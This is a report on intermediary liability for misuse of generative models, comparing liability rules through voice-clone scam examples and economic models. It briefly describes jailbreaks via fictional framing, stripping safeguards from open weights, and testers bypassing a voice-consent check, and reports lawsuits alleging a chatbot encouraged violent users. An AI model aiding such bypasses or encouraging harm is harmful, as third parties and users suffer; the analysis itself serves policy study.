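# Intermediary liability and misuse controls for generative models: strict, shared and safe-harbour rules compared

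## Intermediary liability and the rules being compared

Intermediary liability law determines when a company, called an intermediary, must pay for harm that someone else causes by using its service. Examples of intermediaries include a website that carries a libel, a marketplace that lists a dangerous toy and a bank that passes a payment to a fraudster. Companies that offer generative models (AI systems that produce text, images, audio or code on request) are now in a similar position, because a customer can use a model to write a convincing fraudulent message or imitate a stranger's voice.

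This kind of misuse, in which a person uses a model to harm a third party, differs from malfunction. A chatbot malfunctions when it gives its user a false diagnosis, but a voice-cloning service works as advertised when a fraudster uses it to clone someone's voice.

Courts and legislatures have set different liability rules for different industries. US websites enjoy broad protection for what their users post, UK banks must refund many scam victims, and manufacturers can owe damages for defective goods even if they took care. The law is less settled for model providers, the companies that develop generative models and offer them to others. Ramakrishnan concludes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that ordinary negligence is the only form of tort liability (civil liability for injuring others) that clearly applies to AI developers under existing US law.

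### Why liability reaches beyond the wrongdoer

In principle the wrongdoer should pay. Spier and Van Loo (2025), in *Foundations for Platform Liability*, point out that a person about to upload a faked sex video can avoid the harm at no cost by not uploading it, while a platform has to hire staff or build software to find it. In practice victims often cannot identify the wrongdoer. Even a known wrongdoer may live beyond the reach of the victim's courts or have too little money to pay, and the threat of damages does little to deter someone who will never pay them. Lichtman and Posner (2004), in *Holding Internet Service Providers Accountable*, made the same point about people who write computer viruses, who could cause billions of dollars in losses and rarely had the assets to cover them.

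That leaves the companies in between. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when liability should fall on parties who are not the main authors or beneficiaries of misconduct but might have been able to prevent it. Lichtman and Posner argue that no special rule is necessary if the law can reach the wrongdoer and everyone involved can easily bargain over who carries the risk. In their example, if a delivery driver is easy to identify and can afford to pay for an accident, the driver and employer will divide the risk in the employment contract, whatever the law provides. If the driver has no money, the employer can leave the liability with the driver and avoid most of the cost. A voice-clone scam usually meets neither condition, because the scammer has vanished and the victim has never dealt with the company whose software cloned the voice.

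Where bargaining fails, Lichtman and Posner consider two further features. One is control, meaning the intermediary is well placed to detect or deter the wrong. The other is activity level: a company that must pay even for harm it cannot prevent will raise its prices and do less of whatever leads to that harm. They treat these features as prerequisites for liability, not sufficient grounds for it. For example, a telephone company could reduce crank calls by monitoring calling patterns, but they doubt that liability would be attractive there because doing so would intrude on privacy and block many legitimate calls.

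Even without liability, a service has a commercial reason to control misuse, because it may lose honest users if fraudsters overrun it. Spier and Van Loo find this pressure weakest where the victims are "involuntary bystanders", people who suffer the harm whether or not they use the service. Someone who answers a scammer's call is a bystander to the voice service but a customer of the bank, so the bank has a stronger commercial reason to protect them than the voice service, which may have the scammer as a paying subscriber.

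### The chain behind a generative model

When someone uses a model to harm a victim, several companies are usually involved. The model provider may offer the model as an app, through an API that lets other software send it requests, or as downloadable weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A deployer builds a product on a model it did not develop. A host keeps downloadable weights on a public site. Online platforms carry the resulting messages, posts and advertisements, and banks transfer any money involved.

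| Company | What it can observe | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider, through an app or API | Requests, outputs, account details and patterns of use | A single request, an account, or a deployer's access |
| Model provider, through downloadable weights | Results of its own tests before release; very little afterwards | The release itself |
| Deployer | Its own customers and what they do in its product | Requests and accounts in that product |
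| Host of downloadable weights | The files, their descriptions and the accounts that upload them | New downloads from its own site, though not copies already in circulation |
| Online platform | Accounts, advertisements and unencrypted messages | The spread of a post, or an account's contact with new victims |
| Victim's bank | The customer's payment history, the amount and the new payee | The payment, by a warning, a delay or a refusal |
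| Scammer's bank | How the account was opened and how money moves through it | Withdrawals, if it freezes the account in time |

The choice between offering a model through an API and as a download mainly affects how much control the provider keeps. A provider that keeps the weights on its own computers can watch for suspicious requests, correct the model and cut off a customer at any time. Ramakrishnan explains that once the provider publishes the weights, anyone with modest technical skill can retrain the model to remove its safeguards, and the provider can neither see this nor reverse it. Researchers are trying to build safeguards that survive such tampering, but he says they have not yet succeeded. He also credits open weights with allowing outside safety research that an API does not.

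No company in the table sees the whole fraud. A voice service receives a sample of speech and a script in which a son begs his mother for money, which a dramatist might also submit. The bank sees £10,000 going to a new payee, which could equally be a deposit for building work. A model provider may see even less when its model is used through an API, because it may have the text of a request without knowing who the deployer's customer is. The deployer knows the customer but cannot retrain the underlying model.

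### Misuse controls

A misuse control is any measure that makes misuse harder to carry out or easier to stop. The most familiar is refusal, where the provider trains the model to decline certain requests. Users sometimes get round refusals by "jailbreaking", for example by presenting a harmful request as fiction. Providers therefore add filters, which are separate programs that check the model's inputs and outputs and block material that matches a forbidden category.

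Other controls apply to the customer. Identity checks require proof of who someone is, or of their age or profession, before the provider opens an account or a sensitive feature. Account monitoring looks for patterns across many requests, such as one customer generating hundreds of near-identical pleas for money, which a filter on single requests would miss. Restricted access means offering a capability only to selected users, or keeping the weights private. Ramakrishnan calls the controls available to providers of closed models "decidedly imperfect" but says they still offer substantial protection.

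Voice services have one control of their own, a check that the speaker has agreed to the cloning. In March 2025 Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* found that four of six popular products lacked basic steps against unauthorised cloning. NBC Miami reported that four services (ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo) only asked the customer to tick a box confirming the speaker's permission. Resemble AI required a live recording, which the testers bypassed by playing an old recording from a computer. Descript made the customer record a set consent statement, which is difficult to fake except with another cloning service. Companies selling much the same thing chose checks of very different strength, though the products may have changed since.

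### The liability rules

Immunity protects a company from liability regardless of what it does to prevent harm. The standard example is Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act of 1996, under which a website is not treated as the publisher of what its users post. In *AI and digital governance*, Chaudhry gives three aims for protecting intermediaries: to promote economic growth and innovation, to protect freedom of speech, and to encourage intermediaries to deal with illegal content voluntarily.

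A conditional safe harbour protects a company only while it meets stated conditions. Under US copyright law, for example, a platform keeps its protection if it does not know of an infringement and quickly removes the material when the owner complains. Lichtman and Posner distinguish a safe harbour from an immunity by its requirement that the company take precautions. A company that breaks the conditions loses its protection, but the victim still needs some other rule that makes the company liable.

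Under negligence, the most common such rule, a company is liable only if it failed to take reasonable care. A careful company avoids liability under both negligence and a safe harbour. However, it can read a safe harbour's conditions in advance, whereas under negligence a court decides what care was reasonable after the harm has happened, so the company may guess wrong.

Under strict liability, the company pays for the harm however hard it tried to prevent it. Spier and Van Loo expect more lawsuits under this rule but simpler ones, because the court does not have to reconstruct what the company did and compare it with what it should have done. In product law, however, the claimant usually still has to prove a defect. If the alleged defect is a poor design, the court has to judge the company's choices, which makes the rule more like negligence.

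The remaining two rules govern how a loss is divided among several companies, and a legislature can combine either rule with negligence or strict liability. Joint and several liability lets the victim collect the whole loss from any one liable party, which may then seek contributions from the others. A court can adjust the final shares to each party's blame, but a solvent company may end up covering a bankrupt one's share. Fixed-share liability splits the loss between named parties in proportions set beforehand, such as half each, regardless of who was at fault.

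### One scam under each rule

A scammer subscribes to a voice service, uploads a clip of a young man from social media and ticks the box confirming his consent. The man's mother then gets a call in what sounds like his voice, and she sends £10,000 from her account at bank A to an account at bank B. The scammer empties that account and disappears. Such cases are common enough to make the news. *‘It sounded like my brother’* (Foran, 2026) reports on an Ontario woman who lost more than $12,000, and *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026) describes another version of the fraud.

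The table shows what each company would finally pay, assuming that the mother was not at fault, that the banks owe nothing unless the rule names them, and that the law compensates for lost money. Negligence law does so only in narrow circumstances.

| Rule | Voice service | Bank A | Bank B | Loss left with the victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immunity for the voice service | £0 | £0 | £0 | £10,000 |
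| Safe harbour, conditions met | £0 | £0 | £0 | £10,000 |
| Negligence, reasonable care taken | £0 | £0 | £0 | £10,000 |
| Negligence, care lacking | £10,000 | £0 | £0 | £0 |
| Strict liability (in product law, if the service was defective) | £10,000 | £0 | £0 | £0 |
| Joint and several liability, blame divided 40/30/30 | £4,000 | £3,000 | £3,000 | £0 |
| Fixed shares, as in the UK | £0 | £5,000 | £5,000 | £0 |

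The mother bears the same loss in the first three rows, but the voice service faced different incentives before the call. Under immunity, it would have owed nothing even without a consent check. A safe harbour would have given it a legal reason to meet the conditions, perhaps by closing the account after an earlier complaint, but not to do more. If it had ignored that complaint, it would have lost the protection and one of the lower rows would have applied. Under negligence, the case would probably depend on whether the tick-box was an adequate consent check. A court might well compare it with the recorded statement that a competitor required, and the company could not have been sure how the court would rule when it designed the product.

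The effect of joint and several liability is clearest when one liable party cannot pay. If the voice company is bankrupt, the mother can still collect the full £10,000 from bank A. Bank A then recovers £3,000 from bank B but must absorb the company's £4,000 share, unless the law spreads that sum between the two banks. Under a fixed-share rule with the same 40/30/30 split and no further guarantee, each bank would owe £3,000 and the mother would be £4,000 short.

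The last row is the UK reimbursement requirement, in force since October 2024. It covers authorised push payment (APP) scams, in which a fraudster tricks the victim into sending the money. Bank A refunds the mother and recovers half from bank B, so each bank loses £5,000, and she does not have to prove that either was careless. The rule may lead banks to stop more payments, but the voice service pays nothing and so has no financial reason under the rule to check consent.

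### When a control counts as effective

Compensating victims is a good reason for a liability rule, but it does not show that the rule reduces misuse. The test of that is whether the rule leads companies to adopt effective controls. A control is effective if it lowers total harm, counting misuse that moves elsewhere, by enough to justify the lawful use it prevents.

Displacement is the movement of wrongdoing to services or channels that a rule does not cover. Scammers shut out of one voice service may turn to a competitor or to a downloadable model. Suppose a consent check stops 100 scams a year on one service, each worth £10,000. The service can report that it prevented £1 million of fraud. But if 70 of those scams succeed through a competitor instead, total harm falls by only £300,000, and if 85 do, it falls by £150,000.

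The check that produces this saving also delays narrators and audio editors who use cloned voices lawfully, and turns some of them away. If this costs them and the company £200,000 a year, the check brings a net gain when 70 scams move elsewhere but a net loss when 85 do. Companies may also over-block, refusing or removing lawful use to avoid liability. Spier and Van Loo illustrate this with a piece of content that does 40 units of harm, gives users 15 units of benefit and earns the platform 30. The total benefit of 45 exceeds the harm, but a platform that must pay for all 40 will remove the content because it receives only 30 of that benefit. Such a calculation should exclude a scammer's gains but include the benefits to lawful customers whom a crude filter also blocks.

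People who accept this trade-off still disagree about the remedy. Lichtman and Posner concede that a liable provider will ignore the benefits its lawful customers bring to others, but they would correct this with a subsidy or tax break and keep the duty to take care. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, oppose both broad immunity and broad liability for AI-generated speech, and want rules that encourage investment in particular safety techniques. Either approach depends on measuring harm across all the channels a wrongdoer could use, but a voice service or a bank ordinarily has records only of its own channel.

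## What economic models predict about each rule

Economists usually use a simple model of accidents, associated with Steven Shavell, to compare liability rules. Lichtman and Posner draw on his *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (1987) for their account of indirect liability. In the model, a company spends on care until a little more would cost the company more than it saves.

### One provider and one control

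A provider chooses a level of care, x, which might stand for its spending on filters, identity checks and account monitoring. This care costs c(x). Misuse causes a harm of size H with probability p(x), which falls as care rises, and the law makes the provider pay a share s of the loss. A provider that considers only its own costs chooses x to minimise

c(x) + s·p(x)·H

Society bears the whole loss, whoever pays for it, so the best level of care, x*, minimises c(x) + p(x)·H, the cost of care plus the expected harm. A provider that pays a share s of the harm stops adding care where c′(x) = −s·p′(x)·H, the point at which one more pound spent on care would save it exactly one pound in expected damages. If it pays half, it ignores any measure that prevents less than £2 of expected harm for each pound spent.

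Under immunity, s is zero and the provider takes only the care it needs to keep its customers. Under strict liability, s is one, so the provider's total cost equals society's and it chooses x*. Fixed-share liability leads to a level of care between these two. Negligence works differently because the provider's costs jump if it falls below the legal standard. If the court sets that standard at x*, a provider that meets it spends c(x*) and pays no damages. A provider that falls short pays for its care and the whole loss, a total of at least c(x*) + p(x*)·H. Meeting the standard is therefore cheaper, and exceeding it gains the provider nothing. A conditional safe harbour has the same effect if its conditions require x* and a provider that breaks them must pay for the whole loss.

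Suppose a control costs £2m a year and cuts expected misuse losses from £10m to £4m. It prevents £6m of harm, so it is worth having. But a provider that bears a share s of the losses saves only s × £6m, so it adopts the control only if s exceeds one third.

| Rule | Provider's yearly cost without the control | Provider's yearly cost with it | Adopts it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immunity | £0 | £2m | No |
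| Fixed share of 30% | £3m | £3.2m | No |
| Fixed share of 50% | £5m | £4m | Yes |
| Strict liability | £10m | £6m | Yes |
| Negligence, if reasonable care includes the control | £10m | £2m | Yes |

A half share is enough here because the control prevents losses of more than twice its cost. A further refinement that cost £1.5m and prevented another £2m of losses would also be worthwhile, but a provider with a half share would save only £1m and so would not adopt it.

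Strict liability and negligence lead to the same control but differ in who bears the remaining £4m loss. A strictly liable provider pays it, which restrains its activity level. Under negligence the victims bear it, so the service stays too cheap. Kraakman (1998), in *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability*, counts this among the drawbacks of a negligence rule for employers. He adds that the argument does not apply to public bodies and some non-profits, because it is unclear how higher costs change the size of an organisation that is not subject to market pressure.

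Negligence also requires the court to know roughly where x* lies. If the court sets the standard too low, the provider takes too few precautions. The court can also set it too high, for example by demanding extra measures that cost £3m and prevent only £1m more harm. The provider will comply, because spending £5m on precautions and paying no damages costs less than spending £2m on precautions and paying £4m in damages. Under strict liability the court does not need this information, since the provider itself compares the cost of precautions with the harm they prevent.

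That advantage depends on victims being able to trace the harm to the provider. If they can trace only 30% of losses, a strictly liable provider behaves as if its share were 30% and rejects the control. This is a serious limitation for voice clones, since a victim who hears one on the telephone may never learn which company's software produced it.

### When the control also blocks lawful use

Suppose the same control also blocks lawful use worth £5m a year, of which the provider would have earned £0.5m. The full cost of the control rises to £7m, more than the £6m of harm it prevents. A strictly liable provider still adopts it, because the provider loses only £2.5m (the £2m running cost and £0.5m of lost earnings) and saves £6m in damages. A provider liable for only part of the losses also adopts it if its share exceeds about 42%.

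A provider with a 30% share makes the better choice here only by luck, since it would have rejected the control even if the control had blocked no legitimate use. Lowering the share weakens the incentive to adopt good and bad controls alike, because the provider still ignores the £4.5m that other people lose.

Negligence could do that if the court counts the whole £5m when deciding what care was reasonable, but lawyers dispute whether it should count benefits the provider does not capture. The subsidy that Lichtman and Posner favour could also do it. In the example, paying the provider £4.5m to keep serving the lawful users would raise its cost of adopting the control to £7m, so it would refuse. Lichtman and Posner compare internet providers to restaurants, which bring trade to neighbouring shops, though nobody suggests relaxing the health code to reward them for it.

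The restaurant comparison is less helpful where a company cannot tell good customers from bad ones. A health inspector can close a dirty kitchen without turning away the diners next door, but a crude misuse filter blocks lawful requests along with unlawful ones. A government would also have to estimate the £4.5m, and part of any usage-based subsidy would reward the provider for serving fraudsters.

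Displacement creates a similar gap between private and social benefit. If £4.5m of the £6m the control prevents reappears on other services, society gains £1.5m at a cost of at least £2m. The strictly liable provider still saves the full £6m, because the displaced losses fall on others. Lichtman and Posner give a related reason for not making employers pay when their staff start bar fights. The employee would probably have fought whatever the employer's business, so the employer's activity did not add to the harm. Kraakman reports a refinement from Sykes (1988), who argued that negligence can be the better rule where a company can prevent misconduct that is not properly a cost of its business. Negligence gives the company a reason to take the precaution without making it pay for all the misconduct.

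### Several companies that can each take care

A fraud usually passes through more than one company, and each may have a useful control. Suppose expected losses are again £10m, and a voice service and a bank can each spend £2m to prevent £3m of them. If both act, the combined cost of precautions and remaining losses is £8m, the lowest possible total. If the law splits losses equally, each company would spend £2m to save itself only £1.5m, so neither acts and the total stays at £10m.

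No division of a single loss between the two companies makes both act in this example, because each acts only if it bears more than two thirds of the loss. If the voice service pays for everything, it installs its control but the bank does not, and the total is £9m. The law could give both companies the right incentive by making each pay the full loss, but together they would then pay twice the harm.

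A negligence rule avoids the problem if the court sets the right standard for each company. If only the voice service is careless, it pays the remaining £7m alone. If both companies are careless and share liability equally, it pays £5m. In either case, spending £2m on the control is cheaper. The same reasoning applies to the bank, so each company takes care whatever it expects the other to do. A mixed rule can also work if the voice service pays when it was careless and the bank pays otherwise. The voice service takes care to avoid damages, and the bank then has a full incentive to prevent the remaining losses because it bears them all.

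Victims can take care too. Lichtman and Posner note that a pedestrian could avoid almost every road accident by staying at home, yet nobody concludes that drivers should be immune from liability. Courts instead reduce the damages of pedestrians who were careless. Lichtman and Posner also note a risk of full compensation: neighbours fully compensated for airport noise might use their land to raise livestock or care for the elderly, which are poor uses of land beside a runway. For scams, the strength of this argument depends on whether compensation makes people less careful, which theory cannot settle.

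#### The absent wrongdoer

The person most to blame for a scam has often disappeared. Suppose a court assigns 70% of the blame to the scammer and 30% to the voice service. If each party owes only its own share, the service bears 30% of the losses and rejects the £2m control in the first example. Under joint and several liability, it must also pay the missing scammer's share and cannot recover that money from anyone, so it bears all the losses and adopts the control.

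The result is weaker if several solvent companies divide the scammer's share. Two companies that each bear half the loss still have reason to adopt the control, but five that each bear a fifth would save only £1.2m apiece, too little to justify it. Joint and several liability therefore makes up for a missing wrongdoer, but it does not remove the under-investment caused by splitting the loss among the remaining companies.

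#### Moving the loss by contract

Companies that deal with each other can offset the law's allocation of losses through the prices they agree. Suppose the law places all misuse losses on a deployer, but only the model provider can install the control in the first example. The control would save the deployer £6m and cost the provider £2m, so both gain if the deployer pays the provider an amount between the two to install it. If the law had placed the losses on the provider, it would have installed the same control and charged more for access. The legal rule then makes little difference, as with the delivery driver who could afford to pay.

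Microsoft took on some of this risk by contract in 2023, when it promised to protect paying customers against copyright claims over material from its AI software. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2025), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, suggest that such a promise can attract customers and commit the company to invest more in avoiding infringement. But the promise does not by itself compensate third parties whom the software harms.

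### Harms larger than the company

The model so far assumes that the provider can pay whatever the court orders. A company with assets A can lose at most A, so under strict liability it minimises c(x) + p(x)·min(H, A). Once H exceeds A, further increases in H do not affect its choice.

The problem arises in the earlier example if the £10m of expected losses comes from a 1% yearly chance of a £1bn disaster instead of a thousand scams of £10,000. The £2m control cuts that chance to 0.4%. Under strict liability, a provider with assets of £250m expects to pay £2.5m a year without the control and £1m with it, because it cannot pay more than its assets. The £1.5m saving is less than the control's cost, so the provider does not adopt it, although it would have if the same expected loss had come from small scams. The control saves the provider money only if it has more than £333m in assets.

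Negligence performs somewhat better here. The provider can avoid all £2.5m of expected damages by spending £2m on the control, and it will do so if its assets exceed £200m. If its assets are below £200m, neither rule gives it enough incentive to adopt the control. Kraakman reports Polinsky and Shavell's (1993) general finding that negligence gives a stronger incentive to take care when limited assets shield a party from part of its liability.

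This is the main reason for extending liability beyond the wrongdoer, but it can apply to the intermediary too. Lichtman and Posner assume that the company they would hold liable can pay, but acknowledge that this may not be true, especially when the harm is catastrophic. A large AI company could pay for many voice scams, but perhaps not for an attack on critical infrastructure in which its model played a part. A small deployer might be unable to pay even for the scams.

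Companies can also limit their assets on purpose. Lichtman and Posner criticise taxi businesses that place each cab in a separate corporation, so that a victim can reach little more than one vehicle. They think courts should be sceptical of any company that arranges its affairs so that it cannot control wrongdoers. A provider could similarly sell through a thinly funded deployer and leave that deployer with the liability.

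Compulsory insurance is one remedy, because the insurer would pay and might charge careful providers less. It works best when claims are independent. Lichtman and Posner observed in 2004 that insurers refused to offer substantial cover for computer viruses, which can strike many customers at once. A successful jailbreak of a widely used model could also lead to many claims at once. Where damages cannot deter, the remaining options are penalties that do not depend on wealth or rules that require precautions in advance. Polinsky and Shavell proposed criminal penalties for employees for this reason.

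### Models of gatekeepers and platforms

An intermediary can usually also choose how closely to monitor its customers and what to charge them, but the basic model leaves out both choices. The economics of gatekeepers, such as accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud (Kraakman 1986), is largely about monitoring.

Under strict liability, monitoring customers can increase a company's expected damages. In a 1998 survey, Kraakman describes Arlen's (1994) argument about companies whose employees commit crimes that outsiders rarely detect. When such a company monitors its employees, it prevents some misconduct but also creates evidence of the rest. Suppose that monitoring cuts misuse losses from £10m to £4m but raises the proportion that victims can trace to the company from 30% to 90%. The company's expected damages rise from £3m to £3.6m, and it also has to pay for the monitoring. Safe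 harbours that depend on what a company knows can similarly discourage monitoring.

Kraakman describes several ways to avoid this. One is to keep a company's internal audits from increasing its liability. Another is a composite rule that applies a negligence standard to monitoring but keeps some strict liability for all the harm, so that the company also takes precautions that a court would find hard to judge. He is writing about employers, who direct their staff and set their pay. A model provider has less influence over its customers but can often see what they do, and Arlen's argument depends on such observation.

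#### Harmful customers who pay well

In *Holding Platforms Liable*, Hua and Spier (2024) model a platform that lets firms reach users and sets a price that the firms pay for each interaction. Some of the firms are harmful, and the platform cannot tell which unless it audits them. The cost of auditing rises steeply as the platform tries to catch them all. In the baseline version, the harm falls on people who have not agreed to the particular interaction, and the results are the same if the victims are bystanders. A generative-model provider whose customers can injure strangers is in much the same position as the platform.

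If harmful firms can pay for all the harm they do, their own liability deters them and the platform need not be liable. If they can pay for only part of it, the platform can raise its price until they leave, but this works only if access is worth less to them than to safe firms, after accounting for the harmful firms' own liability. Otherwise the safe firms would leave first, so the platform has to find and block the harmful ones. Voice scammers probably have to be blocked, since a successful scam can bring in far more than an hour of audiobook narration and the scammer does not expect to pay damages.

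Without liability, the platform in that second case does not audit at all, because a harmful firm pays the same fee as a safe one. Hua and Spier find that making it liable for everything the firm cannot pay may go too far. In the simplest case, where the harmful firm pays no damages, the best level of platform damages is

w = d − (α_b − α_g)/θ_b

Suppose that an interaction with a harmful firm has a θ_b = 0.8 chance of causing harm d = 100, and that an interaction is worth α_b = 60 to a harmful firm and α_g = 36 to a safe one. The platform charges 36, the most that safe firms will pay. A harmful firm causes expected harm of 80 for a benefit of 60, so blocking it is worth 20 to society. A platform liable for the full 100 would avoid 80 in expected damages by blocking the firm and lose the fee of 36. Its gain of 44 is more than society's, so it audits too much. If damages were 70, it would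 avoid 56 in expected damages and gain 20, the same as society.

The case for partial liability comes from counting the harmful firm's profit as a social benefit. The model gives platforms, users and all firms equal weight, which is reasonable when the harmful firm sells shoddy goods but hard to defend when it commits fraud. In the example, the harmful firm keeps 24 after paying its fee. If that profit does not count, blocking the firm is worth 44 to everyone else, the same amount a fully liable platform gains by blocking it. The example therefore supports full liability for deliberate fraud.

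Whether strict liability leads to over-blocking depends heavily on how much of the value of lawful use the provider can collect in its prices. The provider in the earlier example earned only £0.5m of the £5m of lawful value it blocked. In Hua and Spier's model, the platform charges safe firms everything that access is worth to them, so it loses that whole value whenever it blocks one by mistake. The lost fees make it reluctant to audit, and Hua and Spier find that the best level of liability is at least as high as it would be without those mistakes.

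The argument for liability weakens when the person at risk is also the buyer. On a shopping site, customers who understand the danger pay less for risky goods, so the platform loses revenue if it admits harmful sellers. If customers can also see how carefully the platform checks its sellers, liability is unnecessary and can even do harm. Liability becomes useful if customers underestimate the danger, cannot observe the checks, or pass some of the harm to others. This market pressure is missing when the victims are bystanders. Strong competition between platforms can also reduce the best level of liability, but some liability is still justified.

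Hua and Spier take the proportion of harmful firms as given in their main model. They contrast their results with those of Zennyo (2023) and Yasui (2022), in whose models sellers decide how safe to make their products and platform liability often makes those products less safe. In Yasui's model, buyers who expect compensation from the platform worry less about a seller's reputation, so the seller has less reason to protect it. This effect may be relevant to deployers, who can make their products safer, but hardly to scammers.

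#### Screening that customers dislike

*Platform Liability and Innovation* (Jeon, Lefouili and Madio, 2021) studies a marketplace where some sellers develop original products and others copy them, sometimes illegally. Buyers can tell the two apart and may enjoy a cheap copy, so only the seller of the original is harmed. The platform avoids liability if it screens to a required level and removes the illegal copies it finds, which is a negligence rule in this report's terms.

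Stricter screening raises the profit on each original product, which should encourage innovation, but it also makes the marketplace less attractive to buyers. If enough buyers leave, original sellers earn less overall and develop fewer products, and the platform, the buyers and both kinds of seller are all worse off. The platform may raise or lower its commission in response. In one worked case, negligence tends to do better than strict liability when copies add little to what buyers gain, or when original sellers have trouble proving their losses.

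The first step of this argument holds only partly for misuse of a model. Most lawful customers gain nothing from scammers and would not leave if the provider removed them. They might leave if the filters refused too many ordinary requests, and deployers would then have fewer users to build for. The damage to innovation depends on how many lawful customers the screening drives away, so it should be small if the screening is well targeted and larger if it is crude.

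### Providers and deployers

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a single provider that supplies several competing companies. These deployers lose reputation or face penalties when safety failures occur. The provider can reduce failures for all of them by training a safer model, and each deployer can add safety training of its own. After investing, the provider bargains with each deployer over the price of access.

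The provider tends to do too little to make its model safer, because it pays the full cost but can recover only part of the benefit in fees. The deployers would collectively be willing to pay for more, but each negotiates separately. Competition generally leads the deployers themselves to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because a safer product lowers a company's costs relative to its competitors'.

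Minimum safety standards never reduce total safety investment in this model, although they may fail to raise it. Suppose each deployer wants 100 units of safety in its product and the provider's training supplies 40, so the deployer adds 60. If a regulator makes the provider supply 70, the deployer adds only 30, and the total is still 100. The total rises only if the provider supplies more than the 100 units the deployers would have reached anyway. A very strict standard can lead the provider to leave the market or deployers to stop using the provider's model.

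According to Tsoy, Laufer and colleagues found in 2025 that a weak safety rule can instead lower safety investment. Their model has one provider and one deployer, and Tsoy attributes the difference in results to its simplified cost function and its lack of explicit competition and bargaining. A provider that expects the law to make deployers fill any safety gap may leave a larger one. Tsoy's provider does not do this, because a better model still earns it higher fees. The two results do not establish whether a real minimum standard would help or harm, but they suggest that its effect depends on how providers charge for safety.

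Tsoy also considers liability for the provider. If the law only moves part of the deployers' existing liability to the provider, safety investment and profits stay the same and access fees rise to cover the difference. Adding new liability encourages safety investment by making each failure more expensive, but also discourages it by making the whole business less profitable. The first effect is larger if safety spending can remove most of the additional cost.

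De Chiara and colleagues reach a different answer about moving liability. They study errors rather than misuse. In their model, a professional such as a doctor or engineer relies on an AI system whose false answers can harm someone else. The developer can invest in accuracy, and the professional can check the system's answers. The developer invests nothing in accuracy if the professional is liable. Making the developer liable leads it to invest, but the professional then often checks too little and takes too many risks. The better rule depends on how much the checking matters, so the case for making the developer liable becomes stronger once systems are accurate enough without human checks.

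Much of this disagreement comes from different assumptions about what buyers can observe. In Tsoy's model, deployers see how much the provider has invested before they agree a price, and in the version with provider liability the contract also fixes how much each deployer will spend. The two sides can therefore agree on the same level of safety whoever is liable. In De Chiara and colleagues' model, the buyer cannot see how much the developer spent on accuracy, so the developer cannot charge more for it and only its own liability gives it a reason to invest. A bank buying a voice system can test whether it refuses an obvious request for a scam script, but would find it much harder to judge how well the system will withstand a determined fraudster. To the extent that buyers cannot judge a system's safety, who is liable matters more than Tsoy's result suggests.

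Tsoy's model covers limited, fairly predictable failures and excludes catastrophic risks, so it offers little guidance on the disasters that would bankrupt a provider. Tsoy also assumes that deployers lose money when their product causes harm. A deployer whose customers defraud strangers may lose little, and would then pay the provider little for a model that is harder to misuse. Open weights further weaken the incentive to invest in safety. Tsoy finds that a company using an open-weight model generally ends up with less safety investment, because it lacks the extra training a paid provider would have supplied. A scammer who downloads the same model has no reason to add safety training.

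## Product liability and negligence applied to misused models

The economic models simplify the liability rules that most claimants face. To recover from a company for misuse of its product, a claimant usually has to show that the company owed her a duty or sold something defective, that this caused her harm, and that the law compensates the kind of loss she suffered. The first two are harder to show when a criminal used the product to cause the harm. Scam victims often have the most trouble with the third, showing that the law compensates their kind of loss.

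### Sellers and their buyers' crimes

Product liability law recognises defects in manufacturing, design and warnings. A cracked bottle has a manufacturing defect, but every copy of a program is the same, so disputes about software mostly concern design and warnings. In many US states, someone who alleges a defective design must identify a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the danger. The mother in the voice-clone example could point to the recorded consent statement that Descript requires. Because Descript already sells a product with that feature, the voice service would struggle to call it impractical.

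A failure-to-warn claim would help the scam victim less. A warning works by informing someone who can avoid the danger, and only the scammer reads the voice service's warnings. An audible label on the cloned speech would reach her, but adding one would be a change to the product's design.

Manufacturers must also allow for foreseeable misuse. People stand on chairs and drive too fast, and a product that becomes needlessly dangerous when they do may be defective. Courts are much more reluctant to hold a seller liable when a buyer sets out to commit a crime than when a user is merely careless. Judges limit such claims by ruling that the seller owed the victim no duty, as Ramakrishnan notes, citing the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of US case law. That ruling ends the case before a jury can consider whether the seller took reasonable care. Courts have held, for example,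 that car dealers need not check whether their customers have valid driving licences.

This reluctance makes sense for a seller that has no further contact with its product or the buyer. A knife maker cannot tell which buyers will use a knife to kill, and making the knife too blunt for murder would make it useless for cooking. The reluctance makes less sense once the seller has reason to distrust a particular buyer. Under the doctrine of negligent entrustment, someone who lends a car to a plainly drunk friend may be liable for the crash. A provider that keeps its model behind an API resembles the lender more than the knife maker, because it can monitor and close accounts. If one customer has generated hundreds of tearful pleas for money in different voices, the provider will find it hard to claim ignorance. A provider that has published its weights is closer to the knife maker, and the main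 question is whether it should have released them. Ramakrishnan lists the careless entrustment of dangerous but non-defective models among the harms that negligence can cover and product liability law may miss.

### Harm to the user and harm by the user

In most of the best-known lawsuits over chatbots, the injured person was the user. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son, who had formed an intense attachment to one of its chatbots, killed himself. In May 2025 a federal court in Florida let most of her case go ahead, including a product liability claim against the developer. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* cites the ruling as a sign that courts are starting to treat AI systems as products, though this court did so only where the claim concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas or expressions in it. The court also allowed a claim against Google as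 the alleged supplier of a component.

Ramakrishnan notes that Character Technologies and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle *Garcia* and four related cases, so no jury decided whether the app was defective and no appeal court reviewed the ruling. The ruling's distinction between the app and the ideas expressed in it could still help a misuse victim, because the lack of a consent check is part of the app's design. It would matter little that she was never a customer, since product law has long let bystanders sue, as when a car with faulty brakes hits a pedestrian. Her difficulty is the scammer's deliberate act, which had no equivalent in *Garcia*.

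Other suits fall between malfunction and misuse. In *First County Bank v. OpenAI Foundation*, filed in California in December 2025, the complaint alleges that ChatGPT endorsed a disturbed man's delusions about his mother and urged him on before he killed her. In litigation over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, a woman similarly alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI has asked a Florida federal court to dismiss her suit, arguing that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack.

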